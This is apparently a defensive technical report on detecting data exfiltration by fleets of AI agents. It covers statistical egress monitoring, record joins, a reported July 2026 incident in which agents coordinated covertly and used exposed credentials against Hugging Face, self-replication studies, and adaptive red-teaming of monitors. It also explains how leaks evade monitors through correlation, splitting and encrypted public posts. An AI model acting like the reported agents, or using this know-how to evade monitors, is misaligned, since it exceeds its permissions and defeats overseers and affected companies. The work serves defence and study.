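For 1,000 agents, √N is about 32. If s is 20 MB and each agent leaks 1 MB a day, the leak is 0.05 standard deviations in one agent's daily record but 1.6 in the fleet's daily total. If the operator also adds up the traffic across days, the leak reaches five standard deviations after 10 days for the fleet, compared with 27 years for a single agent.

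Agents' uploads are rarely independent, however. If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the gain over a single agent is

√(N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

The table applies this to the same leak. It assumes that each day's variation is independent of the last.

| Correlation between agents | Gain with 1,000 agents | Largest gain with any number of agents | Days to reach five deviations with 1,000 agents |
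|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | No limit | 10 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 32 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents' traffic cuts the gain from 32 to 9.5. The standard deviation of the fleet's daily total rises from 630 MB to about 2,100 MB, so the 1 GB leak is less than half a standard deviation. A larger fleet hardly helps, because the gain cannot exceed 1 ÷ √ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and that limit is 10 here.

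An operator could not detect such a weak correlation by comparing two agents, because it would take about 40,000 days of records to distinguish it from chance. But a monitor that assumes independence and sets its alert at three standard deviations would raise a false alarm on about 18% of days instead of 0.135%. The operator can avoid this by measuring how much the fleet's total has varied in the past, because that variation already includes the effect of the correlation.

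### Software releases and other shared causes

Correlation comes from causes that affect many agents at once. When a new version of a popular package comes out, many agents install it on the same day, and some then upload larger build files or test reports. A new model version can change how much every agent writes. An outage makes agents retry their uploads, and people assign more work on weekdays. Some of these effects last for weeks, and then adding up more days helps less than the table suggests.

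The operator can use its own records of releases, model changes and task counts to subtract the effects it can predict. Subtracting the fleet's daily average would remove every shared cause at once, but it would also remove a leak that all the agents share equally.

A comparison group avoids this problem. It uses agents without access to anything worth stealing, like the test runs for rebuilding a baseline, but these agents work alongside the rest of the fleet, with the same model and software and similar tasks. If each group has 1,000 agents, the correlation is 0.01, and shared causes affect both groups equally, the difference between the groups' averages reaches five deviations after about 20 days instead of 110. The comparison fails if the agents without access pad their uploads too.

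### When only some agents take part

Pooling the whole fleet works badly if most agents aren't leaking. Suppose only 30 of the 1,000 agents leak 1 MB a day. Even if the agents' traffic varies independently, the total rises by only 0.047 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.05 in each leaking agent's own record, because the other 970 agents add only noise. If the operator could pool just the 30, and each had a narrow baseline with a standard deviation of 1 MB, the leak would raise their total by more than five standard deviations on the first day.

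Finding the right group is difficult because each grouping the operator tries is another chance for a false alarm. With an alert threshold of three standard deviations, checking 1,000 groupings a day would produce more than one false alarm a day.

Defenders met the same problem with password guessing. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique IP addresses. The attacker was evidently trying to keep each address below the number of attempts at which common tools would block it. But the usernames started at "aaa" and counted upwards across the attacking machines, a pattern defenders could see only by combining the machines' attempts.

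Javed and Paxson, in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, propose a two-step search. The monitor first looks for a statistically significant change in a measure of the whole site's activity, which shows roughly when an attack began and ended. It then identifies which sources active in that period appear to have coordinated. This reduces false alarms because the monitor looks for a group only after the first step raises an alarm. But the attack has to be large enough to change the site-wide measure significantly, and the 30 agents in the example would not be.

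An operator can also run a cumulative-sum test on every source. *Distributed detection/localization of change-points in high-dimensional network traffic data* (2009) notes that a wide-area network has too many addresses to test each one. A fleet of a few thousand agents is small enough for a separate test on every agent, task type and destination. The number of false alarms, rather than the amount of computation, limits how many tests the operator can run.

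### The joins a fleet-level monitor needs

A join links records that have something in common, such as all the uploads made with one credential. This common feature gives the operator a reason to pool the records of some agents and not others.

| Join | What it reveals | Cost of keeping it | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identity | Which agent sent the data | A few bytes per record | Can identify a person if the agent works for only one |
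| Task | Whether the work explains the traffic | Small | Descriptions may name staff or customers |
| Credential | Which agents used the same access | Small, since the log needs an identifier and not the secret | Personal credentials identify staff |
| Destination account | Which agents sent data to the same place | Small, but often requires decryption | May identify people outside the organisation |
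| Time | Which agents started or stopped together | Almost nothing, if clocks agree | May show when people work |
| Content similarity | Which uploads contain the same data | Large for full content, small for fingerprints | Content may include private messages |

The destination account is often the most useful of these. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of uploading to a particular outside account for a harmless reason. On average, one agent would do so each day, and seven or more would do so by chance on only about one day in 12,000. This test counts agents rather than bytes, so it works even when each upload is tiny. Shared causes can still produce false alarms, for example when many agents contribute to the same outside project.

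Timing is weaker evidence, because a release or a batch of new tasks also makes many agents act at the same time. The time window matters too. *ProvAgent* (2026), which describes a system for investigating attacks, assumes that all of a day's alerts belong to one campaign. It acknowledges that this can merge unrelated attacks and split an attack that lasts several days.

Similar software is a good clue to an outside attack, because attackers who spread their attempts over many machines probably run the same tools on all of them. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr start from this idea in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*. The clue is of little use to an operator examining its own fleet, because an organisation's harmless agents all run the same software too.

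Instance identity is easier to rely on inside a fleet than on a public service. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences that track each user's requests under a stable account, and notes that attackers may try to get around them by rotating accounts. In a fleet, the operator assigns the identities, so an agent can't simply sign up for another one. But if the identity doesn't carry over when a sandbox restarts or a task continues in a new session, the agent's history starts from zero.

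### Retention and privacy

Connection records take little storage. If an organisation runs 10,000 sessions a day with 100 connections each, and each record takes 200 bytes, the log grows by 73 GB a year. Keeping the full content at 40 MB per session would take 146 TB a year. A fingerprint, a short code calculated from the content, takes far less space and lets the operator match identical uploads, but not copies of the same data that agents encrypted with different keys.

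Privacy often limits how long records can be kept more than storage does, because an agent's traffic contains whatever its users gave it. Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose needs. An operator could keep daily totals for years, connection records for several months and content for a few days. But the slowest useful test in the earlier table takes 110 days, so an operator that deleted connection records after 90 days would detect the leak after losing the records of who started it.

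Analysts can join records without seeing account names. The operator can replace each name with a code generated from a secret key and look up the real name only after an alarm. *ProvAgent* suggests, as future work, that trusted organisations could build shared baselines without pooling their raw data.

### Shared credentials and the message board

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 shows why each identity in a log has to belong to a single agent. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the internal package store by design. This probably weakened attribution, because a shared credential can't show which agent made a request. Network addresses, if logged, might narrow the list of possible agents. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, but the rebuilt store still answered some requests without any credential, and those requests are no easier to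 attribute.

OpenAI meant to keep agents in separate runs isolated, but they coordinated through a message board in the store. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents took part, 700 of whom joined the attack on Hugging Face. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. OpenAI later disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for such messages.

The investigators had to reconstruct who wrote each message from a copy of the main board and the agents' transcripts. To check how complete these records were, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the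 real time and estimated the times in between.

The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits over six days on site. A log of which agent made each write and when would have made much of this tracing unnecessary.

Telemetry at the internet boundary would have recorded none of these messages, because they stayed inside OpenAI's network. The evidence was much clearer in the store, where the part containing the main board had accumulated about 20 million files and directories. Wijk and colleagues have the impression that, leaving the messages aside, fewer than 5% of these came from ordinary use. Counting new entries from all agents together might have exposed the activity, even though the shared credential hid which agents were responsible.

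### Research on harm split across sessions

Recent research on split activity mostly concerns people who divide a harmful request among several conversations with a model. Detecting these requests involves the same choices as detecting a divided leak, namely which records to join and how to add them up.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) first measured how much splitting a task helps the attacker. They split two harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts and gave them to nine models in 1,080 runs. On average, the attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. Some models were no more vulnerable to the split version.

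Their detector, also called Magnet, uses lists of the components that experts think each kind of attack requires. A language model checks each session's output for these components and records any it finds under the user's ID. Magnet never removes components from this record, and it flags the user once the record contains enough components of any one attack. On 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. A third detector, which judged only the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions, caught 72.0%.

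About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct. If half the scenarios were harmless, the false-alarm rate was about 3.6%. At that rate, Magnet would wrongly flag about 360 of every 10,000 harmless users.

A permanent record prevents an attacker from hiding evidence behind repeated messages. When the researchers copied one session's messages 25 times, the 20-message detector's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell only from 73% to 66%. Permanence would be a problem in a single record for a whole fleet, because a thousand coding agents would soon tick off most components through ordinary work. A separate record for each task or destination account makes more sense. It could link an agent that reads a secret to another that uploads it, which a byte count can't do.

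Magnet finds only attacks that experts have listed in advance, and the test assumed that each attacker used only one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to get in large numbers, such as payment methods, devices and authentication tokens.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three ways of showing the evidence to the same language model. The tests contained 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks. In a harder version, another model tried to rewrite the incriminating sessions so that each looked harmless by itself.

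| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, resembling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 100% | 54% | 21% | 64% |
| All sessions together | 88% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| The 50 highest-ranked entries | 96% | 73% | 0% | 21% |

The model did worst on the rewritten attacks when it read the full logs, even though they fitted well within its input limit. An operator who gives a fleet's logs to a language model should therefore select the relevant records first. The test is too small to give reliable error rates. The 21% in the last column is 3 scenarios out of 14, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 51%.

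Both of these studies join sessions that the monitor already knows belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) instead groups activity from different users by similar content, which could help when an attacker uses many accounts. Six testers spent two months testing successive versions of this monitor with more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing names and wording could scatter one attack across several groups and delay its review. Ambiguous examples also stayed in a group's memory for too long and caused many false alarms. The monitor did flag harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions.

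### Whether copies can coordinate without a channel

An operator can shut down a message board, but copies of one model might still act together because they reason alike. The agents in July provide some indirect evidence of this. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started one elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier. Two agents also introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues believe they came up with the idea independently. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

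Shared training can partly replace communication between agents. According to OpenAI, its research model trained while agents had an earlier message board, and training sometimes reinforced improvised collaboration. Copies of that model may therefore have started with the same habit of collaborating, without needing to agree on it.

But agents can have the same idea and still fail to coordinate. No agent wrote to the first mailbox. The agent that introduced the second mailbox tried to leave a message in another agent's mailbox before that mailbox existed. Even with a working board, agents duplicated each other's work and relied on coordinators to assign tasks. In Azarafrooz's original test, the best design missed only one attack, which relied on unspoken collusion between agents, so a monitor that reads individual messages may not detect such coordination if it occurs.

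A large payload is especially hard to divide among agents that can't communicate. If 1,000 agents each send one of 1,000 pieces chosen at random, only about 63% of the pieces are likely to arrive. Getting all of them would take about 7,500 transfers on average, and comparing the content of the transfers might reveal the repeated pieces. An operator can't rely on this duplication, because agents might be able to divide the work using something they already know, such as their task numbers. A 32-byte key is small enough for one agent to send, so having every agent try would only give the group more chances to trigger an alert.

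Pooling records helps most when all the copies leak in the same way, because their extra uploads add up across the fleet. The rise would also look like the effect of a harmless shared cause, particularly if it began with a new model version. A comparison group can help distinguish leaking from a harmless cause, so an operator should set one up before the update.

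## Finding where the data would arrive

Exfiltrated data needs a receiving end, a place where it arrives and from which it can be used, whether one agent sends all of it or a thousand each send a part. An agent with a human accomplice can leave the receiving end to the accomplice. An agent without an accomplice needs a place that accepts the data, a way to keep it, a way to reach it later and a use for it.

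| Need | Key | Private document | Full set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place that accepts it | Almost any service that takes text | A service that takes files | A server or service that takes very large files |
| A way to keep it | A line of text | A small file | Up to terabytes of storage, usually at a price |
| A way to reach it later | Unnecessary if the agent uses the key at once | One download | A fast link from the storage to the hardware |
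| A use for it | Opening whatever the key protects | Reading or publishing it | Running the model, often on many processors |

If an agent has a key to a service it can reach, it can use the key immediately and never has to store it. A document, however, has to stay somewhere until a person or another agent reads it, and the reader has to know where to look. The agents in July used their message board for this, sharing credentials and files with agents in other runs.

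Weights require far more hardware because they are useless until someone runs them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $5–8 an hour for two H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 2 TB, so holding its weights would require at least 25 H100s, which would cost about $1,500–2,400 a day to rent. Compression shortens the transfer but may not reduce this cost, because the thief rebuilds the weights before using them.

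Someone also has to keep paying the rent. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes software that rents ordinary servers, pays for them in cryptocurrency and rents more when it can afford to, with no human operator after the first server. In tests on replicas of a payment network and a server marketplace, it started with €10,000 and no income, grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40–80 servers running for 510 days. A fairly simple program can therefore keep paying rent as long as it earns enough, but €10,000 would pay for 25 H100s for about a week at best.

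### Who holds the evidence

Each step at the receiving end leaves a trace, but usually with a different organisation.

| Step | Trace | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the data | Destination, time and bytes, plus the account if the proxy decrypts traffic | Sender's organisation |
| Storing it | Account, upload, source address | Hosting service, sometimes the account's owner |
| Fetching it | Download, reader's address | Hosting service |
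| Using a key | Log-in or request | Service that the key opens |
| Running a model | Server rental, GPU load, network traffic | Compute provider, or the owner of a hijacked machine |
| Paying | Payer, amount, date | Payment firm, or a public ledger for many cryptocurrencies |

An operator's egress telemetry covers only the first row. Most of the other records belong to companies that won't look for a leak until someone reports it and may need a legal order before they share anything.

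A key to the operator's own systems is an exception, because those systems log its use. OpenAI's July 19 alert, for example, was about unusual calls to identity systems. An operator can also plant decoy keys that no legitimate program uses, so any use of one strongly suggests theft.

A stolen model on rented hardware creates new rental, usage and payment records for as long as it runs, so investigators have more than one chance to find it, whereas a stolen key may leave a record of a single log-in.

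### Outside places in the Hugging Face incident

In July, the agents needed somewhere outside OpenAI to keep files and run commands. OpenAI describes several such places, and the agents got into them without opening accounts of their own.

| Place | How the agents got in | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Account at a service that hosts software files | Credential already exposed in public | Storing responses, stolen credentials and attack files |
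| Hugging Face users' accounts | Credentials already exposed in public | Creating and writing to public repositories |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Write access through credentials | Holding private data, passing commands and results |
| A customer's container on Modal, a cloud computing service | Application that required no log-in | Running commands and relaying traffic |

The first account belonged to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had its credential by July 9 and used the account until July 13. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the message board for other agents.

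The container was the most useful of these places. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which describes it as a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". Modal confirmed that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers was breached. The agents had taken over one customer's application, so Modal's billing records would have shown a legitimate customer.

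Looking for uploads to newly created accounts, a common way to find a receiving end, would have missed these accounts because they already had owners and perhaps long histories. A better rule is for an operator to flag the first time any of its agents writes to an account, whatever the account's age. This requires decrypted traffic or another record of which account was written to, and it will cause false alarms when agents contribute to outside projects. It also misses an agent that takes over an account the fleet already uses.

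The hosting service and the account's owner can see changes that the sender can't, such as an unusual kind of file or a log-in from an unfamiliar network. They can also act earlier. A service that searches public places for its customers' credentials and revokes any it finds would have closed some of these routes before the agents found them.

### How two companies recognised one incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had recorded more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them. It could see that the attacker worked from many short-lived sandboxes and moved its control point between public services. OpenAI had its own records of the same agents, but nothing yet linked them to Hugging Face's.

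The link between the two companies' investigations emerged on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found in the Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI recognised the shared incident when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. OpenAI writes more cautiously that the matching credentials made a shared incident possible. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found both the host name of OpenAI's package proxy and the same Organization 1 account.

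The three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence, though each supports a slightly different conclusion. Long random credentials don't match by chance, so the same stolen credentials had reached both investigations. But a thief can pass credentials on, so the match alone doesn't identify who stole them. The host name pointed to OpenAI, although an attacker could plant another company's host name to mislead investigators. The outside account tied both sets of records to the same storage location, but its credential was public, so someone else could have used it.

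The companies had been in contact since July 17, when OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer. If Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's host name and passed it on, OpenAI could have recognised it that day without investigating. It could not have matched the credentials that early, because it found them only after the alert on July 19. Victims of an intrusion can therefore save time by sharing host names and account names before they know whose they are. They can compare long random credentials by their fingerprints, without revealing the credentials.

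Much of the detailed evidence came from a third place, the agent's logs on a code sandbox. In a passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face explains that it used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13. If the agent had deleted them, it would have left a much poorer record of what it did, whatever the network logs at either end contained.

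### Whether an agent could keep a stolen model running

The most demanding kind of receiving end is a new machine to which an AI agent copies itself and keeps the copy running, which researchers study as autonomous replication. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, splits this into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines without coming back under human control. Its 20 groups of tasks use simulated outside services where possible.

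The best of seven models was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions, this was true for nine groups. If the tries are independent, this requires a success rate of only about 7% per try. A real agent might also get ten tries, but each failure could leave a trace.

The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching fake ID, and they struggled with realistic defences around weights and with setting up copies that kept running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows that the best success rate on 11 of the 20 groups rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Installing copies and keeping access remained the weakest steps, and the institute had seen no model try to replicate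 unprompted.

RepliBench tests the steps separately, so it can't show how often an agent would complete all of them. Air and colleagues tested a whole sequence in May 2026. An agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, copy a model's weights and software to it, and get the copy to answer requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude models copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, because Claude's users don't have access to its weights. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

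| Model | Runs | Gained control of the server | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Each new Claude release got further through the sequence. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them but rarely got the copied model to answer, and Opus 4.6 mostly managed both. Qwen3.5-122B often failed to hand the copying over to a second agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse, but it refused 46 of 82, so its success rate over all attempts was about 15%. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures probably understate what current models can do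 on the same test.

In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three more machines in under three hours, and each copy attacked the next machine without human help. The servers were easy targets because each had one known type of flaw, no intrusion detection and login details within reach. The researchers had also told the agent where to look and provided a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think finding exploitable GPU servers on the internet is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

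The copying is easy to see if someone monitors the right link. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 GB, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. A cap of 1 MB per second would stretch that transfer to 33 hours. But large transfers are normal at an AI company. In some runs, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, so that machine's egress telemetry would contain no large upload. An agent couldn't do this with secret weights.

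An agent that runs on hijacked hardware doesn't have to pay for computing. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that runs an open model on the GPUs of machines it has taken over. Smaller infected machines send their queries to those GPU machines. In 15 trials, each lasting a week, on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8%. Such a worm leaves no rental or payment record and faces no identity check. The owners of the hijacked machines would still have records of GPU load and of traffic between infected machines. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so the trials don't show how hard a stealthier version would be to find.

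Keeping copies running when defenders are actively trying to stop them is harder than making them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considered "rogue deployments", groups of agents running inside AI companies without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

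*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds that the gap between component tasks and replication under realistic constraints "remains substantial". It bases its judgement on replication on two studies from 2025, one of which is RepliBench, so it doesn't cover the full sequence that Air and colleagues tested. The July incident narrows the gap further, because agents gained and used computing power on real companies' systems for several days. But those agents were looking for test solutions and had no need to run a copy of their own model there. Nobody has yet shown an agent stealing a frontier model's weights and keeping the model running while people try to stop it.

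### Identity checks by compute providers

A compute provider that verifies its customers' identities could refuse an account to an agent acting alone, or help investigators trace the account afterwards. In January 2024, the United States proposed a general requirement that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers (reproduced in Justia, 2024), but it has apparently not finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In 2026, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by the identity-check company VOVE ID, described the final rule as still to come.

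A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give certain foreign companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or other listed countries. Suppliers must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must treat it as a warning sign if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information. The government is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

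This rule would rarely affect an agent with stolen weights. Its threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is 30 times the 25 H100s needed to hold the trillion-parameter model. The checks cover which company a customer belongs to and where that company is based, so they also wouldn't reveal that an AI agent was using a legitimate customer's account.

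Stricter checks on individuals would make it harder for an agent to open an account. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with long-running agents, the researchers had to create the agents' accounts, and they wrote that an agent can't obtain "an identity, a wallet, or standing" on its own. The claim about wallets is too strong, because Dogariu and Pouwelse's software creates a new wallet for each server it rents. An identity is harder to get, and the models in RepliBench failed to fake one. But AISI expected better image generation to improve the models' results substantially, so a check based on photographs may not work for long.

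Even a perfect check at sign-up can't prevent the takeover of an account whose owner has already passed it, and takeovers become more attractive if accounts are harder to open. Providers would therefore need to repeat some checks when an account's behaviour changes, for example when a customer who has only run a small website suddenly rents dozens of GPUs.

### When the agent posts the data publicly

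An agent may not need a private receiver, because it can post data where anyone can read it. If it published a model's weights, for example, strangers could store them and run them on hardware they paid for, and no rental or payment record would lead back to the agent. The agent would still have to get the weights past any limit on outgoing data. People would probably notice the post soon, since the plan only works if they find it, but by then some of them would have copies.

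Encrypted posts are harder to notice. Anyone can download them, but only someone with the decryption key can read them, so agents can use a public repository to pass private messages. OpenAI reports that on July 12 agents publicly posted encrypted secrets from Hugging Face's systems, and that agents in other runs later downloaded and decrypted them. The hosting service may log each download, but automated programs also copy public files, so a download doesn't identify the intended reader.

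Detection then depends mainly on the sender's record of the upload and on what the hosting service can recognise. The sender needs to know which account received the data and whether the agent's task called for a public post. The host can scan for readable credentials but not for encrypted ones. If both miss a stolen key, the first evidence of the leak may be a log-in with that key.

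## Testing the telemetry with the model as the adversary

An operator can stage leaks to look for gaps in its telemetry. Otherwise, the first sign of a leak may be a log-in with a stolen key, which is too late. The easiest test is to replay known attacks and count the alerts, but this covers only the routes that earlier attackers took, and an adversarial agent would look for others.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

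Researchers have measured this difference most clearly in defences for language models rather than networks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attackers that revised each attempt based on earlier ones succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two of the defences, as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks had worked, compared with more than 95% of adaptive ones.

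Running more fixed attacks doesn't make up for a lack of adaptive ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 fixed attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while a search that adapted to the model's replies succeeded in 5.0% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because the target model was vulnerable, so it overstates the failure rate for attacks in general.

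Telemetry might hold up better than these defences did. Someone attacking a language model sees each reply and can tell whether the attempt worked, whereas a leaking agent usually gets no sign of an alert until someone acts on it. An operator can find out how much this helps its own detectors only by testing them against an adversary that adapts.

### Setting up the test

The operator should begin with a claim that the test could prove wrong. For example, the operator could claim that if an agent in a coding sandbox tries to send a 100 MB file to an outside account within two weeks, then in at least 95% of attempts an alert will go off before 10 MB has left. This fixes the payload, the setting and the pass mark before anyone sees a result, whereas "our telemetry detects exfiltration" is too vague because it specifies none of them.

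The test should run in an isolated copy of the environment, with the real detectors and thresholds but no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes such a copy of the institute's research platform, completely separate from the live platform but with identical detection systems. A model started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

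Testers should check that the test environment is isolated before the adversary starts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 hacking exercise with deliberately open internet access, in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during exercises. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A test of egress telemetry therefore needs stand-ins for the code hosts and registries on the allowlist. Each stand-in should have several tenants, so the adversary can try to use the wrong account without touching a real one.

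The data to steal should be dummy data in several sizes, such as 32 bytes for a key and 100 MB for source code. Each attempt should use a different random string, so that finding the string at the receiving end shows that it got out. Testers should count the data that the receiver can reconstruct, as in the game that Rinberg and colleagues used to define security. Random data doesn't compress, so larger files should contain material that compresses about as well as the real payload, with random strings scattered through it as markers.

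Ordinary agents should work on realistic tasks in the test copy alongside the adversary model. Otherwise almost any transfer stands out, and nobody can count false alarms. In AISI's exercise, one of the detection systems flagged unexpected traffic from the test copy. If the copy was normally quiet, that traffic may have been easier to notice there than on the live platform.

The adversary should be at least as capable as the agents the operator runs. Its instructions should explicitly tell it to get the marked data to the receiving end without triggering an alert. It also needs a high limit on computation, because AISI has found that raising this limit changes how capable an agent appears. The scoring should reward hiding as well as getting the data out, and ending an attempt at the first alert gives the adversary a stronger reason to hide. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez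 et al., 2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated networks, but measured the attackers' success by the planted data they captured or the machines they took over, not by whether they escaped notice. As of July 2026, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so a high score there is not evidence that a model can hide.

Human experts should attack the same copy, because they may think of routes that the model doesn't. More than 500 people took part in an online competition run by Nasr and colleagues, and they succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. But a human stand-in has an advantage over an agent, because nobody records what the human is thinking. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and METR (2026) concluded that the company's monitors would have caught the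 researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

The defenders shouldn't know when an attempt will start. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) pitted an AI defender against AI imitations of five hacking groups and gave the defender a half-hour head start. Staff who read logs for months between incidents are unlikely to be as alert. An operator could let a few managers choose the start times within a three-month window, record them and halt an attempt if it gets out of control. Everyone else should treat each alert as real until the response is complete. Knowing that a test is under way can make people dismiss a real problem, as in June, when OpenAI's responders traced an alert to an evaluation and let the run continue.

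A leak that takes months is hard to test live. The operator can instead add the adversary's planned transfers to stored logs and run the detectors on the combined logs. This tests the thresholds but not the response, and the adversary can't change its plan partway through.

### What the adversary knows about the detectors

A test result means little unless the tester reports what the adversary knew. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers that know everything about a model, those that see its output scores, and those that see only its final output. The levels below adapt this idea to egress telemetry.

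| Level | What the adversary knows | Comparable real agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outside view | Its task, its tools and which requests the proxy refuses | One that has to guess what else the operator records |
| Design | Also which logs the operator keeps and what kinds of alerts it uses | One that has read internal documentation |
| Full | Also the baselines, thresholds and exemptions, and whether each attempt triggered an alert | One that can read the monitoring system |

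Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the design, so that a defence doesn't depend on keeping it secret. An agent might really have full knowledge, since the agents in July read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Agents can also work out a lot on their own. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

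Suppose the telemetry catches 95% of attempts when the model has only an outside view and 20% when it has full knowledge. Reporting both figures shows the operator that its thresholds and exemptions need protection too. The 95% alone would hide how much the telemetry depends on secrecy, and the 20% alone would understate its value against an agent that has to guess. METR (2026) qualified its conclusion about Anthropic's monitoring in a similar way, noting that what an agent could have done depended on information about the monitoring that models usually have a hard time guessing. A bandwidth cap should give the same result however much the model knows.

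### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes moved before the first alert | Dummy data that the receiver can reconstruct from what left before the alert | Data that leaves between the alert and the stop |
| Time to alert | From the first byte of dummy data leaving to the first alert | Whether anyone understands the alert |
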